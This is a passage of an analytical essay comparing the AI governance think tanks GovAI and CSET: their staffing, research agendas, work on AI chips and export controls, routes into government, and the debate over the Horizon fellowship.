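GovAI's focus on catastrophic risk partly explains whom it hires. CSET's researchers often study a rival state, which leaves records that they can count and translate. No one has yet started a pandemic with the help of AI, so researchers studying that risk have to model how it might happen, using uncertain numbers. When GovAI's Luca Righetti did this for bioterrorism in 2025, he had six subject-matter experts and five "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, review the result. General reasoning ability and a tolerance for guesswork are useful in this work, and GovAI can look for both in a 25-year-old with no government experience.

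Money and location also mattered. CSET had $55 million and an office in Washington, where former officials are easy to find. In its early years, GovAI had much smaller grants and was based in a university full of doctoral students. With CSET's budget, it might have hired some former officials too. But GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as the year before, and used part of the increase to more than double its number of fellows. Training therefore seems to be a settled choice and not just what GovAI could afford.

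CSET also trains people. One of its original goals was to prepare staff, students and affiliates for "key roles within the policy community", and some of them have entered government. GovAI has a wider idea of where its alumni should go, and counts jobs at Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the successes of its 2025 fellows, along with jobs at think tanks and the UK's AI Security Institute. This fits the catastrophic-risk frame, in which AI companies as well as governments are expected to act. It also exposes GovAI to the criticism that it supplies capable staff to the companies creating the risk. Whether that criticism is fair depends on how much influence the alumni have inside those companies.

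### What the 60% figure means

By GovAI's count, about 60% of former fellows hold longer-term jobs in AI governance a year after the three-month fellowship. The rest are mostly in graduate education, temporary jobs or other fields. This is good evidence that many fellows stay in the field. The figure may understate GovAI's contribution by its own standards, because GovAI counts broader AI safety work as another field.

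The 60% rate is much weaker evidence that the fellowship caused these careers. GovAI picks fellows partly because they seem likely to do well in AI governance, and many would presumably have found such jobs without the fellowship. In a cohort of 81, a 60% rate means about 49 people in longer-term roles. If 45% of the cohort would have got there anyway (an invented number), the fellowship would have added about 12 of them. A fair test would compare the fellows' careers with those of applicants who narrowly missed a place. There must be many of these among 18,000 applications, and GovAI would learn more from tracking a hundred of them than from another survey of its alumni.

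GovAI collected the data behind the 60% figure itself and doesn't say how many alumni it covers or exactly what counts as a longer-term role. The figure comes from earlier, smaller cohorts, because none of the 2025 fellows had been out of the programme for a year when the report appeared. The programme has since grown quickly, and it may be harder to find good jobs for 81 people than for 24.

GovAI had earlier asked alumni to estimate the fellowship's effect on them. The average respondent thought it had sped up their career by a year and increased their future impact by 50%. This question is at least about cause and effect, but it seems hard to answer about one's own career, and people who enjoyed the fellowship were probably more willing to reply.

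### Does the field recruit people who already agree?

Some critics object to this way of building a field. In a 2024 First Monday paper, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community", a group with shared ideas about what counts as knowledge. They examine how it forms through online forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, AI safety research, and prize competitions. In their view, recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other, because newcomers learn which questions matter from the people who recruit them and then produce research that makes those questions look more important. Members take the shared assumptions with them when they move into companies, universities and policy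 organisations.

GovAI's staff choose its fellows from a huge pool of applicants, and many alumni and affiliates go on to organisations where like-minded people already work. By 2025 its affiliates included the chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, the head of talent at RAND and the head of AI policy at CLTR. GovAI's director of operations, Abraham Rowe, came from Rethink Priorities, which launched IAPS.

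But the national-security world also recruits its own. Matheny and Murdick had both worked at IARPA, and half of CSET's founding team would have fit in at the Pentagon. Nearly every profession, including surgery, chooses and trains its successors, which is little reason to think its members are wrong about their subject. It matters more whether people who reject the shared assumptions can still get hired, publish and change their colleagues' minds. Counts of fellows and job placements don't show this. GovAI could provide better evidence by reporting how many fellows are doubtful about catastrophic risk when they arrive, and how many are when they leave.

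### People who belonged to both worlds

Toner has also worked in both circles. As a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, she advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI. She then studied Chinese AI in Beijing as a research affiliate of GovAI, before joining CSET at its founding. She now runs CSET and sits on GovAI's board.

Toner's career makes it hard to separate national security from catastrophic risk. She had worked for CSET's funder, and her strategy post at CSET gave her some influence over what the centre studied. That doesn't show that the funder placed her there to keep the centre focused on catastrophe. She was one of eight people, most of the others had come from government and universities, and her knowledge of Chinese AI would have qualified her for the job whoever had funded it.

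Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, sits on GovAI's board with Helen Toner, and in June 2019 they both testified at a congressional commission's hearing on technological competition with China. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's research director, is also an adjunct fellow at CNAS. Lennart Heim, who studies compute, was an adjunct fellow at GovAI while working at RAND.

The two groups naturally share an interest in China and compute. Someone who wants to know whether two governments could agree to slow down AI development needs to understand Chinese AI policy, and so does someone who wants America to stay ahead. Both groups can hire the same expert without resolving their disagreement.

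## What did each frame lead researchers to study?

From the two think tanks' founding until 2023, GovAI's researchers mostly asked how the world could get safely through the arrival of very powerful AI, while CSET's researchers asked how the United States and its allies could keep their technological advantages and avoid accidents. Both groups studied China, compute and arms races. They differed less in their topics than in what they wanted to know about each one and whose behaviour they hoped to change.

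### Dafoe's agenda

GovAI's early questions come from *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda that GovAI's founder first drafted in July 2017. Dafoe asks readers to imagine that a leading AI laboratory sees a breakthrough coming. With a big push, it could develop techniques within 6 to 24 months that outperform people at tasks such as hacking, persuasion and perhaps AI research itself. Dafoe then asks what the laboratory and governments should do, and what everyone will wish they had found out beforehand. Dafoe defines the problem of AI governance as preparing for this scenario and for AI's other high-stakes effects.

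He lists four ways in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. Cheap surveillance and autonomous weapons could make a dictatorship nearly impossible to remove. AI could lead a great power to start a preventive war, or speed up a crisis until nobody can stop it from turning nuclear. Developers could build superhuman systems whose goals conflict with human values, with extinction as one possible result. Constant competition could force everyone to give up more and more of what they care about to keep up. Only the third risk requires an AI system with the wrong goals, while the others involve power and rivalry between people, as one would expect from a scholar of war and peace.

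Dafoe divides the research into three parts and compares each to an aspect of planning a new city. The technical landscape corresponds to the price and strength of steel, politics to the conflicts between developers, residents and businesses, and ideal governance to the master plan.

On the technical side, Dafoe first asks whether powerful abilities will arrive one at a time or many at once. If they all arrive together, most work on the order of their arrival is wasted. Adding a missing ingredient could produce such a sudden jump. Suppose progress depends on whichever of three inputs is scarcest, so that progress = min(X, Y, Z). If Y and Z are both 1 and X is 0, progress is 0, and raising X to 1 lifts progress to 1 in a single step. X could be a better algorithm in a world that already has plenty of computers. Dafoe also asks whether AI will make attack easier than defence, and how the inputs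 to AI are distributed between countries. He singles out China as "relatively poorly understood and potentially pivotal".

In the part on politics, Dafoe asks whether autonomous weapons would let a dictator repress a population without the consent of his officers, who have historically been one check on such leaders. He also asks when states might securitise AI research. Securitisation is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures.

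Dafoe also asks whether a race becomes more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks. A developer two years ahead could spend six months on safety tests and keep its lead, while one two months ahead would lose it. He considers this plausible but not settled, and cites a different model in which competition is most intense when the racers are far apart. If close races are more dangerous, he writes, AI leaders should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading, which is also what an official who only wanted America to stay ahead would advise.

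Dafoe describes four possible international bodies for avoiding or ending a race. The weakest would only set safety standards. A stronger one would also check compliance and authorise sanctions. A third could enforce the rules itself, and a fourth would control the dangerous technology directly, as American planners once proposed for atomic energy.

Ideal governance is about what people would build if they could cooperate. Its research questions include which values different publics, companies and governments share, and what voting rules and guarantees would persuade powerful states to accept a common institution. Dafoe suggests, for example, that countries might be able to commit now to sharing future wealth, because nobody yet knows who will own it. He admits that ideal governance is the least developed part of both his agenda and the field.

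The 2018 agenda has no separate part for practical policy, but Dafoe soon added one. In slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) posted, he lists policy as a fourth heading and describes it as translating long-term goals into near-term actions.

### CSET's research lines

CSET's early work focused on chips and their supply chains, the movement of skilled people, Chinese science and military purchasing, and cyber operations. Ben Buchanan's "AI triad" connects much of this work. AI systems use computing power to run algorithms that learn from data, and CSET presents these three ingredients as a framework for national-security decisions. A country can build up each ingredient, buy it, or try to deny it to a rival.

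CSET also studied where AI talent comes from. According to CSET's summary, Remco Zwetsloot and Will Hunt concluded that American chip companies depend on foreign graduates and workers, and that large new immigration restrictions would hamper efforts to bring advanced chipmaking back to the United States. This is a national-security argument, because a country whose strength depends on skilled immigrants becomes weaker if it turns them away. Officials who think of security as keeping foreigners out may not like it.

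In the centre's early years, CSET's China researchers searched Chinese-language purchasing records. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy analysed nearly 350 AI-related equipment contracts that the Chinese army and state-owned defence companies had awarded in 2020. To study Chinese science, researchers could use publication data, including the Map of Science.

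These methods are better at showing what China is trying to do than how well it is succeeding. A contract shows that a military unit ordered a system but not that the system works, and the most secret purchases probably never appear in public records. Counting papers can also overvalue quantity relative to quality. Still, a few hundred contracts are much better evidence than a single speech by a general.

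In CSET's *Automating Cyber Attacks* (2020), Buchanan and colleagues went through the stages of a hacking operation to see which ones machine learning might change. Dafoe's agenda also covers cyber operations, but he treats them partly as small-scale versions of later, larger dangers, and hopes that solutions found now will also work on the larger ones.

### Two studies of AI chips

Saif Khan and Alexander Mann wrote CSET's *AI Chips* (2020), a 72-page report on the hardware behind modern AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the fullest case for governing AI through that hardware. Four of its 19 authors were at GovAI, five worked at OpenAI, and the rest were mostly academics.

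| | CSET, 2020 | Sastry and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Why does advanced AI need specialised, up-to-date chips, and what does this mean for national competitiveness? | How can control over compute help to govern AI? |
| Properties of chips | Speed and cost-effectiveness; production concentrated in the United States and allied democracies | Detectable, excludable and quantifiable; production concentrated in a few companies |
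| Evidence | Engineering trends, a model of chip costs, positions of national industries | Growth of training compute, size and power use of data centres, existing policies |
| Recommendation | Protect the American and allied advantage | No single policy; a menu of measures, with safeguards |
| Whose behaviour should change | American and allied governments, in order to limit what China can do | AI developers and cloud providers in any country, through governments and other rule-makers |

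Both teams settle on chips after ruling out software, data and algorithms, which are so easy to copy that a government can't do much to control them once they are public. Chips are physical objects that few companies can make.

Khan and Mann then have to show that a country using older chips would fall behind, and they do this by comparing costs. AI chips carry out many calculations at once and use less precise numbers, which makes them tens or even thousands of times more efficient for AI than general-purpose chips. They calculate that a thousandfold improvement equals 26 years of ordinary progress in general-purpose chips. Newer chips also have smaller transistors, which use less electricity. Khan (2020) combines the two effects in *Why AI Chips Matter*. Up-to-date manufacturing makes a chip at least 10 times more cost-effective over a three-year life, and specialised design makes it another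 10 to 1,000 times better for training, so the combined advantage is between 100 and 10,000 times.

The evidence includes a model of what chips cost to make and run. eeNews Europe's *5nm wafer costs double says AI chip report* describes one calculation for a hypothetical chip the size of an existing Nvidia processor but with 90.7 billion transistors instead of 15 billion. A wafer would hold about 71 of these chips at $238 each, or roughly $17,000 a wafer. Few outsiders had published such detailed estimates, and readers can use the model to see which assumptions matter.

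The cost argument applies more strongly to companies than to states. Khan estimated that training a leading algorithm cost up to $100 million. On older chips a tenth as efficient, the same training would cost up to $1 billion, which hardly any laboratory could have paid in 2020. A government might have paid that much for a military system it badly wanted.

In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, Khan (2019) had already identified photolithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon, as the best place to apply pressure. Only the Dutch company ASML made the most advanced kind, at more than $100 million each, and only ASML and Japan's Nikon made the next best. Khan argued that if the Netherlands, Japan and the United States together refused to sell China this equipment, Chinese factories would eventually be unable to make chips more advanced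 than 90 nanometres. Smaller is better, and leading AI chips were already at 16 nanometres or below.

Khan acknowledged that controls had drawbacks. China accounted for 28% of Nikon's revenue and 15% of ASML's, companies might move operations to countries without controls, and China could retaliate. But by April 2020 he was writing that the allies' advantage "must be seized upon", and that a concerted effort could keep China from making state-of-the-art chips for at least a decade.

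Sastry and colleagues need different facts because they want to govern everyone who trains very large models, including American companies. They point to four properties of computing hardware that would help. The first is detectability, which comes from the size of the equipment. A cluster of 20,000 leading Nvidia chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and they cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. The second is excludability, meaning that whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it. The third is quantifiability, meaning that a regulator can count chips and measure their performance, which is hard to do with talent. The fourth is a concentrated supply chain, in which a handful of companies dominate design, lithography and manufacturing.

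The case for governing compute also depends on compute mattering enough to be worth governing. The amount used to train notable systems had doubled about every six months and grown by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. Chip performance per dollar had doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from spending more on chips. A company that wants to be at the frontier therefore has to buy equipment that is hard to hide.

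According to the authors, these properties could let governments see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets the resources to do it, and enforce rules against reckless use. They consider measures such as an international register of AI chips, physical limits on connecting chips to one another, and a requirement that several parties approve a risky training run. They also discuss slowing the pace of AI progress. The authors disagree about which of these measures would be desirable, and they recommend leaving small-scale computing alone.

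They admit that finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its computers are doing, and that a small specialised model could be dangerous without using much compute. They also warn that restrictions on chip sales, which the United States had imposed on China by 2024, can worsen tensions and block harmless uses. They call for research into more precise alternatives.

Both papers rely on a concentrated supply chain, but in different ways. If the few essential companies had all been Chinese, chips would still have been a good point of control in Sastry and colleagues' sense, but CSET's policy would have been impossible. The papers also differ in how they rely on the other properties. A government that wants to keep chips out of China needs to know where they are going. A regulator worried about a reckless developer also needs to know how many chips the developer is using and, ideally, what for.

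The comparison isn't entirely fair to CSET. Khan and Mann wrote before ChatGPT, when few officials were thinking about regulating large models at home, and they aimed mainly to explain the technology. They also hoped that AI's development would increase global stability and be "broadly beneficial for all". Sastry and colleagues had four more years of evidence, including CSET's *AI Chips* and Buchanan's triad, both of which they cite. But when Khan and Mann turn from explanation to policy, they go straight to the advantage of the United States and its allies.

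### Work that crosses the divide

The borrowing began earlier and went in both directions. CSET took part of its case for export controls from GovAI's founder, Dafoe. In the endnotes of his 2019 brief, Khan explains why chips are strategic by citing a forthcoming paper by Dafoe and Jeffrey Ding. They argue that a company buying from the cheapest foreign supplier ignores a risk to its country, which could suffer badly if the supplier cut it off. This risk matters most when there are few suppliers and buyers can't easily switch.

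Ding had already written *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), a report that most people would have attributed to CSET from its title alone. In it, he gives his address as Dafoe's centre at Oxford and thanks Helen Toner, among others, for comments. The report covers subjects a national-security analyst would want to know about. According to GovAI's abstract, Ding compares China's AI strategy with its earlier technology plans, connects that strategy to hardware, data and talent, and builds an index of countries' AI potential.

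The report fits GovAI's purpose because Dafoe's agenda called for this kind of research on China, and because an exaggerated account of a rival's progress can help start a race. Some of Ding's findings were reassuring. Shephard Media's *Insight* reported that he described Chinese academic writing on AI and military revolution as "largely abstract and speculative".

CSET moved in the other direction in 2021, publishing on AI safety. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, by Tim Rudner and Toner, introduced policymakers to three technical problems: making systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions, making their workings understandable to people, and getting them to pursue what their designers meant. The last problem is central to many fears about superhuman AI. *AI Accidents*, by Zachary Arnold and Toner, described how AI systems could fail and recommended sharing information about accidents, funding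 safety research and working with other countries. Neither paper's argument depends on a foreign enemy. Both conflict with a national-security frame concerned only with superiority, but they fit Danzig's version, in which accidents threaten even the country that is ahead.

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) offered a vocabulary that suits both groups. Analysts usually divided AI's dangers into misuse, where somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. But AI's effects on nuclear deterrence and cyber conflict "do not fit neatly" into either category, according to GovAI's abstract. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore added a third category, structure, meaning the incentives and circumstances under which people make decisions.

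If AI becomes very good at finding submarines, a country that depends on submarine-based missiles to retaliate after a nuclear attack may fear losing them and put its forces on higher alert. Its rival may then do the same. War would become more likely even though the technology worked perfectly and nobody misused it. To find such risks, an analyst can ask whether AI creates new trade-offs between safety and performance, or makes competition look like a contest that only one side can win.

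Structure also affects AI. A company that fears losing to a competitor may skip a test, and its system may then fail. That failure is an accident with a structural cause, so the categories overlap. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later forum post that builds on the essay, warns that a category reserved for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. The distinction still helps in choosing a remedy. Police can stop a criminal and engineers can fix a fault, but the two nuclear powers in the example would probably need an agreement.

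The idea of structural risk resembles Danzig's idea of emergent effects, which may have influenced it. Dafoe cites Danzig in his 2018 agenda and thanks him for his input.

### Frame, skills or audience?

Each programme left things out. Dafoe says that he concentrates on extreme risks at the expense of moderate and small ones, and he declines to say which questions should come first. An official could not learn from his agenda which machines to control or which visa rules to change. CSET's chip papers treat American AI developers as an asset to protect and don't consider whether they might be a source of danger. CSET's main lines of research also included little on ideal governance. The founding frames could explain these gaps, but so could the skills of the staff or the requests of the people they advised.

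Differences in skills seem the weakest explanation, because some people changed subjects when they changed organisations. In 2018 Carrick Flynn co-wrote a paper with Dafoe and the philosopher Nick Bostrom on public policy for superintelligent AI. By February 2020 he had written CSET's recommendations on export controls. Zwetsloot compiled a reading list on AI and international security for the Future of Humanity Institute before he studied chip workers for CSET. Two careers are not much evidence, and people may move because their interests have already changed. But CSET clearly had staff who could have written about the long-term future. Khan and Mann could also have applied their knowledge of chips to the oversight of American laboratories.

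Researchers' skills do help explain their methods. CSET could count Chinese contracts because it had hired people to read them. Dafoe warned that he might say too little about subjects outside his expertise. In 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he also advised newcomers to consider their background and comparative advantage instead of searching for the most neglected problem. If they follow this advice, what the field studies will depend partly on who joins it.

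The influence of CSET's frame on its choice of topics is hard to separate from that of its audience. Khan and Mann open by saying that the American government was considering how to control the spread of AI technology, so they were answering a question that officials already had. Few of those officials were likely to ask for a design for global institutions, or for limits on American laboratories. What officials wanted therefore explains CSET's choice of topics at least as well as its frame does. The accident papers are some evidence that CSET did not study only what officials wanted. Danzig had complained that defence officials gave accidents too little attention, so they probably had not requested these papers.

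GovAI's case is clearer. Dafoe says he focused on extreme risks because he was writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritize extreme stakes, including many effective altruists. He chose readers who already accepted the catastrophic-risk frame, though he had other potential readers. By his own account, leaders of governments and companies were already asking for policy guidance in 2018. He responded with a list of questions for researchers, many of which would take years to answer.

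## How did each organisation reach government?

People from think tanks reach government by four main routes. Some take government jobs, and others work in government on loan while an outside employer pays their salary. Others stay outside and testify to legislators or brief officials. A few help draft rules, as officials or invited experts. Current and former staff of CSET and GovAI have used all four routes, CSET's mainly in Washington and GovAI's mainly in Europe.

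Some routes into government give people far more power than others. A witness at a hearing speaks for a few minutes and can't make anyone act. The staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates security policy for the president, can spend more than a year pushing one idea through the agencies. Former CSET researchers say they did this with export controls on AI chips.

### Taking office

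Matheny worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). CSET's *Former IARPA Head Lands Three New White House Tech Roles* lists his posts as deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, NSC coordinator for technology and national security, and deputy director for national security at the Office of Science and Technology Policy. He had already run IARPA, so he would have been an obvious candidate for such jobs even without CSET.

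Tarun Chhabra, a former CSET senior fellow, became the NSC's senior director for technology and national security. CSET described his task as assessing America's competitive position in emerging technology. Ben Buchanan, the cybersecurity scholar on CSET's founding team, also joined the NSC as a director for technology and national security, then became the White House special adviser on AI, according to *International AI Policy* (2024), a transcript from the think tank CSIS. Legal Tech News' *Former White House Special Adviser* (2025) dates the adviser post from June 2023 to January 2025. Unlike Matheny, Buchanan had never worked for the Pentagon or an intelligence agency, so his research at Georgetown and CSET probably did more to get him hired.

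The most senior government official to come from GovAI is Jade Leung, who helped found it and was its head of research and partnerships from 2017 to 2020, BusinessCloud reported. She worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, according to Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), and later became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. In August 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer also made her his AI adviser, and she split her time between the two jobs. Her experience at a leading AI company may have helped her into government more than her time at GovAI did.

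The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* says Leung will help the country prepare for the impacts of "transformative AI". Open Philanthropy and GovAI were using that term years earlier, when few officials did. The notice covers economic growth at least as much, so her appointment doesn't mean Starmer had adopted GovAI's original framing of AI.

### Working on loan

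Buchanan entered the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970, which lets federal agencies borrow people from universities and some non-profits. An assignment works like this:

1. An agency finds somebody outside government with skills it lacks.
2. The agency and that person's employer make a written agreement about the assignment.
3. The person works at the agency for a limited time but remains the outside employer's employee.
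4. The employer goes on paying salary and benefits. The agency may repay the employer or let it bear the cost.
5. The person goes back to the old job, or finds a permanent one in government.

The fourth step matters most in any argument about influence because it determines who pays. Buchanan's papers, which the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, show that Matheny brought him in while Buchanan was directing CSET's CyberAI project. Georgetown kept paying him, and the federal government repaid the university at the end of each month. Taxpayers therefore paid for his work, and Georgetown and its donors did little more than advance the money for a few weeks.

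Nobody outside government can easily count such loans. Agencies don't have to report them to the federal Office of Personnel Management, as Senator Ted Cruz complained in a letter the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. The terms of Buchanan's loan became public only because a newspaper asked for the documents about five years after he started.

GovAI also seconds staff to outside bodies, and in 2025 it increased the number. Hosts included the UK's technology department and the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies that sets policy standards. Two of the seconded staff supported the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit. GovAI describes the secondments as a way for its research scholars to get direct experience of policy. They are junior compared with Buchanan's assignment, and nobody has credited them with a major policy.

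### Who was behind the October 2022 chip controls?

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. It controlled the chips through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. An advanced AI chip that Nvidia designs in California and a contractor makes in Taiwan therefore needs an American licence before anyone can ship it to China. For foreign chipmaking machines, the administration negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan instead of imposing the rule.

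Buchanan gave his account of the policy in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025. A small group arrived at the White House in 2021 convinced that computing power would decide progress in AI, because they had noticed that AI systems improved predictably as developers used more of it. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, listened to them at a time when most of his colleagues were thinking about Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine. The proposal then had to pass through a slow process in which other agencies could object. In one meeting, somebody addressed him as "Professor Buchanan" and told him that he had worked out the theory but the people in the room were dealing with practice.

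He names four colleagues in the group. Two of them had a clear connection to CSET.

| Person | Tie to CSET | Government role | Evidence of a part in the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Buchanan | Founding team; directed CyberAI project | NSC director, later special adviser on AI | His own account; Semafor called him a key architect |
| Tarun Chhabra | Former senior fellow | NSC senior director | Buchanan names him |
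| Saif Khan | Wrote its early papers on chips | White House | Buchanan names him |
| Tantum "Teddy" Collins | None known; previously at Google DeepMind | NSC staff | Buchanan names him |
| Chris McGuire | None known | White House | Buchanan names him |
| Jason Matheny | Founding director | Three White House posts until June 2022 | Buchanan recalls him asking where else the approach could work |

The public record clearly shows that people from CSET held relevant jobs and had argued for this kind of policy beforehand. Khan proposed in 2019 that the Netherlands, Japan and the United States jointly withhold chipmaking equipment from China. In a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article, Buchanan urged Washington to think less about data and more about computing power.

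The main evidence that this group caused the controls is Buchanan's own account, and he is openly proud of the policy. Semafor's description of him as "one of the key architects", which the Washington Examiner quotes, supports his account but may come from the same circle of people. The resemblance to Khan's plan is suggestive, but companies in those three countries dominated the market for the most important machines, so any competent official would have approached the same governments.

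Other officials clearly shaped the policy. Buchanan calls his view "maximalist" and says he would have gone further and faster. He wishes the 2022 rule had measured chips by performance density, roughly their computing power for their size, as a revised rule did in 2023. He would also have restricted high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, much earlier. If the group had written the policy alone, it would presumably have got more of what it wanted.

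CSET's former staff probably sped up the controls and helped decide which technologies they covered. It's much less clear that the United States needed them to adopt such controls at all. Drafts exchanged between agencies would be better evidence, since they could show who proposed each threshold and who objected.

The group also had an argument that suited its audience. According to Buchanan, officials justifying the controls cited nuclear weapons and codebreaking before very powerful AI. A colleague who considered human-level AI a fantasy could therefore still support the controls.

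### GovAI and the rules for AI companies

GovAI's clearest role in drafting rules was in Brussels. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", but leaves much of the detail open. A Code of Practice explains how companies can meet those duties, and GovAI's Markus Anderljung helped draft it as a vice-chair. GovAI says other staff gave expert opinions on the Act's scope through the European Commission's research centre. Alan Chan, a GovAI researcher, has begun work on another code, about telling people when they are dealing with an AI system.

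Anderljung's role is easier to document than Buchanan's because Anderljung held a named position in a public process. But it is as hard to tell how much the code reflects his views as how much the chip controls reflect Buchanan's.

GovAI also advises AI companies. Most leading AI developers have written safety frameworks, which set levels of risk they consider unacceptable and describe how they will stay below them. GovAI's researchers comment on these frameworks and explain them to policymakers. In 2026 they planned to study how companies could comply with new legal requirements in California, New York and the EU. GovAI helps to write a code, advises the companies that have to follow it, and trains people who later work at those companies. These roles give it unusually good knowledge of what is practical. They also give it some reason to stay on good terms with the industry, although its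 funding in 2025 came from foundations and individual donors.

CSET has no comparable role with AI companies. It was founded to focus on national security, so it directs its work to the government, which is the only body that can impose policies such as export controls.

### Testimony and briefings since January 2025

CSET kept its access to Congress under President Trump, although several of its best-placed alumni had left office with President Biden. In 2025 Helen Toner testified to a House Judiciary subcommittee on how trade secret protection affects American AI development, and in July William Hannas testified to the Senate. In October John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, gave the keynote at a CSET conference on Chinese AI. It drew partly on the centre's study of Chinese military contracts, which CSET says informed congressional oversight of chip exports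 to China.

CSET's researchers also advised military leaders, briefed congressional staff and security agencies on biotechnology, and answered the administration's request for information on skilled immigration. When the administration published its AI Action Plan, CSET's Owen Daniels told BBC News that parts of it resembled his colleagues' earlier recommendations. CSET's influence is only one possible explanation for the resemblance, and most of this list comes from CSET's own annual report. But the hearings are on the public record, and they show that Republicans were willing to listen to a think tank whose founders had served under Biden.

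CSET's choice of topics probably helped it reach government. Its first spring symposium was called "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition", a title unlikely to alarm a Republican committee chairman. The keynote speaker was Alan Estevez, who had run the Commerce Department's export-control bureau when it issued the October 2022 rules.

GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to central London in April 2025, partly to be closer to the people it advises. That November it held an event on the two years since the Bletchley summit, the first major intergovernmental meeting on frontier AI. The speakers included Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, and Leung, by then the Prime Minister's adviser. GovAI also hired two research scholars to work on American policy. They studied export promotion, labour statistics and the cost of building data centres rather than extinction risk.

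### The Horizon fellowship and its critics

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places technical experts in government offices and think tanks. It grew out of CSET but is independent of it. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot, who had studied the AI workforce at CSET, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that he often met people there who knew the technology but had no policy experience. He said that hiring them was risky and that he had few programmes to send them to.

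Fellows first get about ten weeks of part-time training in how policymaking works. They then talk to possible hosts and, if both sides agree, work full time for one of them for a year or two. Horizon provides the money, with a 2023 base salary of $105,000 for most fellows and $70,000 for junior ones. Fellows and their hosts decide what the fellows work on. Open Philanthropy incubated the programme and provided nearly $3 million for the first class in 2022.

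The dispute began with Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023). It reported that the three senators leading work on AI legislation with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for companies developing advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows had gone to the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments, and to CSET and RAND. Critics said the network drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing.

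Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. The financial version of the charge needs each of these steps to hold:

1. Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, an AI company, in 2021.
2. His foundation paid for Horizon's fellows.
3. Fellows influenced laws on AI.
4. Those laws would favour established companies such as Anthropic.
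5. Moskovitz would profit.

The first two are documented. The third is plausible because Open Philanthropy said on its website that fellows would help draft legislation, but the Senate offices that responded said that senators or senior aides made the decisions. The fourth is disputed. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden exactly those companies and help their smaller rivals. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June. Moskovitz promised to put any return on his stake into philanthropy, and in 2025 he moved the stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity.

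The financial charge therefore looks weak. It is harder to dismiss the simpler objection that a rich man with strong views about AI paid for staff in the offices that were deciding what to do about it. He could be sincere and still get more of a hearing than people who can't afford to pay for Senate staff. Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. But in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Levine said the foundation had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows.

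CSET, which hosted fellows, also faced questions about its funding. Its spokesperson, Tessa Baker, said it kept "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations.

Critics of this network should also consider its size. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) puts 2022 federal lobbying spending by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft at nearly $69 million. That is about 23 times what Open Philanthropy set aside for the first Horizon class, although a fellow inside a Senate office may have more influence than a lobbyist outside it.

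In July 2024 Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to four federal agencies, according to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. He asked how they had completed more than 100 tasks under Biden's executive order on AI after hiring only 150 people, and suspected that they had borrowed staff under the IPA. He concluded that "large AI technology companies" were shaping policy from the inside, but his evidence concerned salaries funded by Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, not employees sent by companies. His complaint about missing records is fair even if his other claims are wrong. The letter to the Commerce Department doesn't mention Horizon, CSET or Buchanan by name.

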